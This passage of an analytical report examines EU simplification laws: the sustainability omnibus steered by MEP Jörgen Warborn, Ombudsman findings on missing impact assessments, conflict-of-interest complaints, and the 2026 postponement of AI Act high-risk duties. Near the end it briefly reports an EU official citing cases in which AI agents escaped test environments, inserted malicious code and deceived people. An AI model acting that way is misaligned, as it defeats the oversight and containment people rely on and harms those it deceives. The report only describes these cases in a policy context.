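| Parliament, November 2025 | Over 1,750 employees and €450 million | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
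| Final law | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |

The final law exempted fewer companies from reporting than Warborn had proposed, but more from due diligence. His June draft would have kept both duties for a manufacturer with 4,000 employees and a turnover of €1 billion, while the final law requires it only to report. A company with 2,000 employees and the same turnover would have been exempt from reporting under his draft but must report under the final law.

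When the Commission presented its simplification proposals in February 2025, it estimated that they would save companies about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs. That figure includes changes to the EU's carbon border levy and investment programmes, so the savings from the two sustainability laws alone are smaller. The final law covers fewer companies than the Commission proposed and should save them more, but it leaves investors with less information and workers in supply chains with less protection. A full impact assessment would have tried to weigh those losses against the savings.

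### A package without an impact assessment

In October 2024 Warborn promised that the EPP would veto any Commission proposal without a full impact assessment. Four months later the Commission published the sustainability omnibus without one, and Warborn welcomed the proposal and took charge of it.

His position is defensible up to a point. In that speech he valued assessments partly because they quantified the cost of new rules, and this package was meant to remove costs. The Commission also had its assessments of the original laws, and it published a shorter analytical document in place of a new one. But he had demanded assessments for all proposals, and the old ones had supported broad duties. The organisations that complained to the European Ombudsman questioned how the same studies could justify cutting those duties.

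The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. She looked at the due diligence part of the omnibus together with proposals on farming and migrant smuggling. In November 2025 she found procedural failings in all three cases that together amounted to maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) contains some striking details about the omnibus:

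- A senior official told the departments by email to prepare a "staff working document". Officials took this to mean that no full impact assessment was needed. The email gave no reason.
- The Commission justified the omission by urgency, but its own documents called simplification a "priority". Anjinho pointed out that the two words do not mean the same thing.
- The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal. Even the fast-track procedure allows 48.
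- The Commission kept no clear record of checking the proposal against the EU's climate goals, which the European Climate Law requires.

The Commission replied that its rules on assessments were not legally binding and allowed exceptions in urgent cases. Demanding duties were about to take effect, and it wanted to postpone and simplify them at the same time. Its spokesperson Arianna Podestà had said in July 2025 that it acted quickly "to avoid unnecessary delays and additional costs", according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman asks European Commission for clarification on drafting of first omnibus*. The deadlines explain the hurry over the stop-the-clock directive better than they explain the hurry over the cuts, since Parliament and the Council spent the rest of the year on the cuts.

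In February 2026 the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions and to consider clearer criteria for urgency, but maintained that it had been right to act urgently on the omnibus. Two months later it listed its criteria, which included a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho considered this too vague, because almost any political priority could then be treated as an emergency. She nevertheless closed the three cases on 23 June 2026, and said in her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that she would wait to see how the Commission revised its rules.

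RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that check the quality of new rules, studied the first six omnibus packages in *The omnibus for simplification process*. It welcomed the aim of simplification but found that the process had not always been structured or transparent enough.

Anjinho did not judge whether the evidence for the omnibus was good enough. She left that mainly to the Council and Parliament, whose lead negotiator on the file was Warborn. Parliament can supply missing assessments itself, as it had done for the migrant smuggling proposals. Warborn has made no known comment on the Ombudsman's findings. In March 2026, after the omnibus had passed, he did steer a resolution on better law-making through Parliament that called for thorough assessments when the EU repeals laws.

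### The complaints about SME Europe

On 15 December 2025, the day before Parliament's final vote, the French environmental group Bloom announced a complaint against Warborn, alleging that he had concealed his presidency of SME Europe when he became rapporteur. Agence Europe's *Omnibus I* (2025), which reported the complaint, noted that he had listed the post in his declaration of private interests.

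Ten other organisations, among them Transparency International EU and the European Federation of Journalists, filed a separate, more careful complaint that day with the committee that advises Parliament on its members' conduct. They acknowledged that he had declared the post. They objected to a second form, which he submitted on 20 March 2025 when he took on the omnibus, and in which he stated that he knew of no conflict of interest on that file.

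Transparency International EU's *Complaint on potential conflict of interest regarding Jörgen Warborn MEP* (2025) describes SME Europe as a separate legal body, listed in the EU's register of lobbyists, that tries to shape laws in favour of small firms. The programme for SME Europe's forum on 29 April 2025 listed Warborn as its president for one item and as rapporteur for another. The complainants argued that the public could reasonably doubt his impartiality, and that EU case law treats such an appearance as enough for a conflict of interest. They said there "may" be a breach and asked the committee to investigate.

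Warborn is not known to have replied personally, but the EPP Group (2025) answered for him two days later. It said that his position was honorary and openly declared, that the EPP funds and governs SME Europe, and that SME Europe has no companies as members. It called the allegations politically motivated, citing their timing.

The EPP's answer is strongest on money, since neither side has suggested that SME Europe paid Warborn. His voters would also roughly expect the leader of his party's small-business network to argue for small businesses. The EPP's answer is weaker on the lobbying register. If SME Europe is only a forum for elected politicians, it is odd that it registered as an organisation that seeks to influence EU law.

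Bloom went much further in February 2026, when it published a report with *Der Spiegel* and the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* accusing the EPP of letting US fossil fuel companies and the Trump administration dictate its line on the omnibus. Bloom also describes a new complaint, signed jointly with Transparency International, about Warborn's declarations. These are allegations by a campaign group that opposed the omnibus. The advisory committee consists of members of Parliament, and Transparency International EU's *Enforcement set up by MEPs, for MEPs* criticises it for having no real capacity to investigate. The committee has announced no finding for or against Warborn.

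## The postponement of AI Act obligations and Warborn's part in it

While Warborn was working on the sustainability omnibus, other politicians started asking for a similar delay to the AI Act. On 6 June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council, put the idea to the EU's telecoms ministers. Poland's secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, argued for a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was willing to consider it if the standards and guidance came late, as Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels*.

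Later that month Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister and leader of Warborn's party, the Moderates, raised the matter with the other EU leaders. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported that he told the Riksdag it was confusing to bring the Act into force without common standards, and warned that Europe could fall behind technologically. He was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). Arba Kokalari, the Moderate on the internal market committee, said that week that if the standards were not ready, "we should stop the clock for certain parts of the AI Act".

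The Commission at first refused to pause the Act. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in July, as quoted in Anticoruptie.md's *The Wrong Pause* (2025). In September former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi also called for a pause, and businesses were asking for two years. On 22 September a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Warborn hosted his seminar on technology rules the next morning, but his reported remarks there were about regulation in general, not the Act's timetable.

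Volman had ruled out less than Regnier, rejecting only an overall moratorium and not a delay to one part of the Act. On 19 November the Commission proposed such a delay for high-risk systems. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the Commission attributed the delay partly to member states that had not done their share of the work.

### From proposal to law

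In January 2026, Kokalari became co-rapporteur for the internal market committee and Michael McNamara for the civil liberties committee. Both already sat on Parliament's working group on the Act's implementation, which McNamara co-chaired, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026).

Parliament's most important change was to set fixed dates for the postponed high-risk duties to begin. The Commission had wanted them to begin after it formally confirmed that companies had the means to comply, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. If that confirmation never came, the duties would have started anyway, at most 16 months later than originally planned (Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025)).

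Under the Commission's version, a software firm could not have known its deadline until the Commission announced it. A fixed date lets the firm plan, but the duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, which is the problem that prompted the delay. Postponing the duties again would require a new law.

The two committees backed the joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Kokalari said that companies needed clarity on whether they were high-risk. She did not want the EU to "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". McNamara was pleased that the compromise had the support of "at least the centrist parties" and included a ban on nudifier apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. On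 26 March the plenary adopted the position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council, then chaired by Cyprus, reached a deal early on 7 May. The committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)). Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

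### The 174 abstentions

According to HowTheyVote.eu, 135 of the abstentions came from three groups to the right of the EPP: 62 from the ECR, 51 from Patriots for Europe and 22 from Europe of Sovereign Nations. In March, all but two of the members of these groups who voted had backed Parliament's position.

They mainly complained that the final deal did too little. Piotr Müller, who followed the file for the ECR, announced his group's abstention in the debate on 15 June, and the other two groups also thought the simplification did not go far enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In March Parliament had wanted lighter AI duties for medical devices, radio equipment, toys and other products with their own safety laws, but the final law gives full relief only to machinery. The ECR Group also objected to new powers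 for the Commission. The Patriots tried to have the agreement rejected but lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions.

The other 39 abstentions were more mixed. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained. Of the 73 French members who took part in the vote, 57 abstained. The Greens and the Left thought that the EU had given in to blackmail and had no need to reopen the Act. Both groups welcomed the nudifier ban, but 35 of 46 Greens voted in favour, while 31 of 41 members of the Left voted against.

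### What the law changed

The delay itself has three parts:

| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Once compliance tools exist, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Once compliance tools exist, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
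| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

The 20-person firm that sells CV-ranking software therefore gets another 16 months to comply. It must still meet nearly all of the original obligations by then, though registering the product in the EU database should take less paperwork.

Slightly larger firms gain more, because the law extends many of the Act's concessions for SMEs to "small mid-caps", an EU category for companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 staff. These concessions include lower maximum fines, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026). A company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million used to risk a fine of up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules, but as a small mid-cap it now risks at most 3% of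 turnover, or €3 million. SMEs and small mid-caps also get priority in any "sandbox" that the Commission's AI Office sets up for testing AI systems under supervision.

The law also changes the rules for AI in physical products. Makers of machinery now only have to follow the safety law for their sector, which must give the same level of protection as the AI Act. Medical device makers still have to comply with both their sector's law and the AI Act, but the Commission must publish guidance on doing so with as little extra work as possible. The definition of a "safety component" is also narrower. AI that only assists the user or improves performance no longer automatically makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, software that saves electricity in a lift could fall outside the definition, but software that controls the doors would still be covered.

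Not all the changes make the Act lighter. The AI Office becomes solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect companies on site. This is probably the shift of power that the ECR disliked. Developers may also process personal data to find and correct bias where strictly necessary. That could help the CV-ranking firm, which can hardly check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing applicants' ethnicity.

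The nudifier ban was a new restriction that the Commission had not proposed. It followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The ban covers images, video and audio. Companies can still sell general image generators that have adequate safeguards against such use. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

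### What was not postponed

Most of the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, a point the law firm Morais Leitão stressed in *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026). The core duties, such as labelling deepfakes, apply to both older and new systems, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026).

The omnibus also left in place the original bans, the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine providers of those models from August 2026. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, which matter most to companies like the CV-ranking firm, but much less of what applies to the companies behind the main chatbots. It is therefore misleading to say that the AI Act has been paused.

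### Warborn's own part

Warborn's documented part in the postponement is a single vote in June, and even that is an inference from the totals.

Warborn did not take part in the vote on 26 March. His name is in none of the three lists for that vote in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), while his party colleagues Kokalari, Jessica Polfjärd and Tomas Tobé all voted in favour. This was probably not a protest, because he also missed the next vote that day, on a UN convention about the sale of ships, and may just have been away. Members have two weeks to record how they meant to vote, and he did not do so.

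Warborn, a Swedish member of the EPP, must have voted in favour on 16 June, because all 21 Swedish members voted, none of them abstained, and no EPP member voted against.

Warborn has made no known statement on the delay, though he may have commented on social media or in the plenary debate of 15 June. When the EPP Group welcomed the Commission's proposal in *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025), it quoted Eva Maydell and Lena Düpont. Warborn's interview with Swedish Enterprise about the original AI Act proposal took place years before the delay was proposed. He came closest to asking for a delay in 2022, when he and two colleagues wanted fines under the Act to start a year later than the Commission had proposed.

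Kokalari negotiated the outcome, though it fits Warborn's views, since machinery makers got the kind of sectoral exemption he had asked for in 2022. She had already called publicly for a pause in June 2025, seven months before she became rapporteur. The Swedish news agency TT's report on her appointment, carried by European Newsroom, mentioned Warborn only as the colleague who had sought far-right votes for his own simplification package the previous autumn.

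### How it compares with the sustainability omnibus

In both Warborn's package and Kokalari's, the Commission proposed to postpone and soften duties shortly before they were due to start. Supporters of both argued that the rules weighed too heavily on business, especially smaller firms. Neither proposal came with a full impact assessment, which Warborn had once demanded for every proposal. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticised this and called the Commission's estimates of the savings overly simplistic and one-sided.

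No known source calls the sustainability omnibus a template for the AI omnibus, and the Commission did not reuse the earlier package's most practical feature, which is some evidence against the idea. In 2025 it had proposed the delay and the cuts separately, and Parliament approved the delay in five weeks. For the AI Act it put both in one text. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main lobby group in Brussels, asked the Commission to separate the "necessary delay from the substantive reform" (*AI Act delay is not enough* (2026)). That did not happen, and the law took eight months from proposal to publication. Until late July, a careful company had to prepare for a 2 August deadline that would probably be postponed.

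Keeping everything in one text helped members who wanted more than a delay, because they could attach other demands to legislation that had to pass by August. The nudifier ban became law this way, whereas a separate bill would have had no such deadline.

The two files also passed with different majorities. Warborn's sustainability omnibus passed in November 2025 with the votes of groups to the right of the EPP, after his deal with the centre had failed. Kokalari shared the AI omnibus with a liberal, and in June the EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens supplied 373 of the 423 votes in favour, so she did not need most of the right. The AI omnibus was probably easier for the centre and the left to accept because it required smaller concessions from them. Most high-risk AI systems remain high-risk and their obligations will apply later, whereas the sustainability omnibus permanently removed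 many companies from the reporting and due diligence rules.

### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for the delay is that the EU was not ready. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (February 2026) pointed out that the standards would not be finished in time, the official guidance was still pending and several member states were still setting up their enforcement authorities. It said that without these, "compliance is not realistically possible". DIGITALEUROPE speaks for companies that benefit from a delay, but Parliament's own research service described much the same problems. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) noted delays in naming national authorities and in publishing standards and compliance tools.

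The standards are voluntary, so "not possible" is too strong. But the 20-person firm might have had to pay lawyers to interpret the law, and then pay again once the standards came out. In some countries it might have had no regulator to ask.

Critics reply that the EU should have fixed these problems instead of moving the deadline. The digital rights network EDRi argued in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that the institutions should have supported the Act with guidance, resources and strong enforcement. It called on lawmakers to reject the deal, which it saw as a dangerous precedent. The criticism has some merit, because the Commission and the member states were responsible for much of the unfinished work that they then cited as a reason for delay. But by spring 2026 it was too late to write the standards by August, and rejecting the deal would have left companies without them.

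Some opponents of a general pause accepted a short one. In *Don't abandon our values* (2025), Kai Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben wrote that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". They objected to using the delay to deregulate, and to giving way to the US government, which had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcing the Act. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German EPP member, so the party's staff did not all agree. Voss voted for Parliament's position in March.

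The delay harms the people these systems assess. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, told Euronews that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased AI model, or pay more for insurance because of their predicted health, without knowing it. He was criticising the whole digital package, which also proposed looser data rules, so the delay explains only part of his example. Until December 2027, the Act will not require developers to test lending systems for bias before selling them. No estimate exists of how many people this will affect.

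The delay also seems unfair to companies that prepared on time. If one recruitment software firm paid for a quality system in 2025 and its competitor did not, the competitor now has 16 more months of lower costs. In *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise welcomed the delay, but the organisation's Adam Ack said that companies already mapping their AI systems would be best prepared when the pause ended. He is right about the work that will still count in 2027, but that is less help to a small firm that needs the money now.

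The last objection is that the Act itself is badly designed. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) argued that postponing rigid rules solves nothing unless the EU also builds in ways to adjust them as it learns how they work. The omnibus fixed some specific problems, such as the double rules for machinery, but it did not create a general mechanism for adjusting the rules. The EU had to pass a new law to move a date, which lends some support to the objection.

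### The debate in late 2026

The argument over the Act continued after it was published. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who later ran public policy at Meta, called the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 draft did predate ChatGPT, but lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models largely because of systems like ChatGPT.

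By October, however, many people were asking whether the Act was strong enough. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported that the EU insisted it was, because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face large fines or bans. Virkkunen, who had been open to a delay in June 2025, now praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, she pointed to cases that summer in which agents had escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. Critics also said the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

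The duties most relevant to those incidents apply to powerful general-purpose models, and the omnibus did not postpone them. The Commission can no longer cite a start date as a reason for not acting on these duties, and the complaint about resources is more serious.
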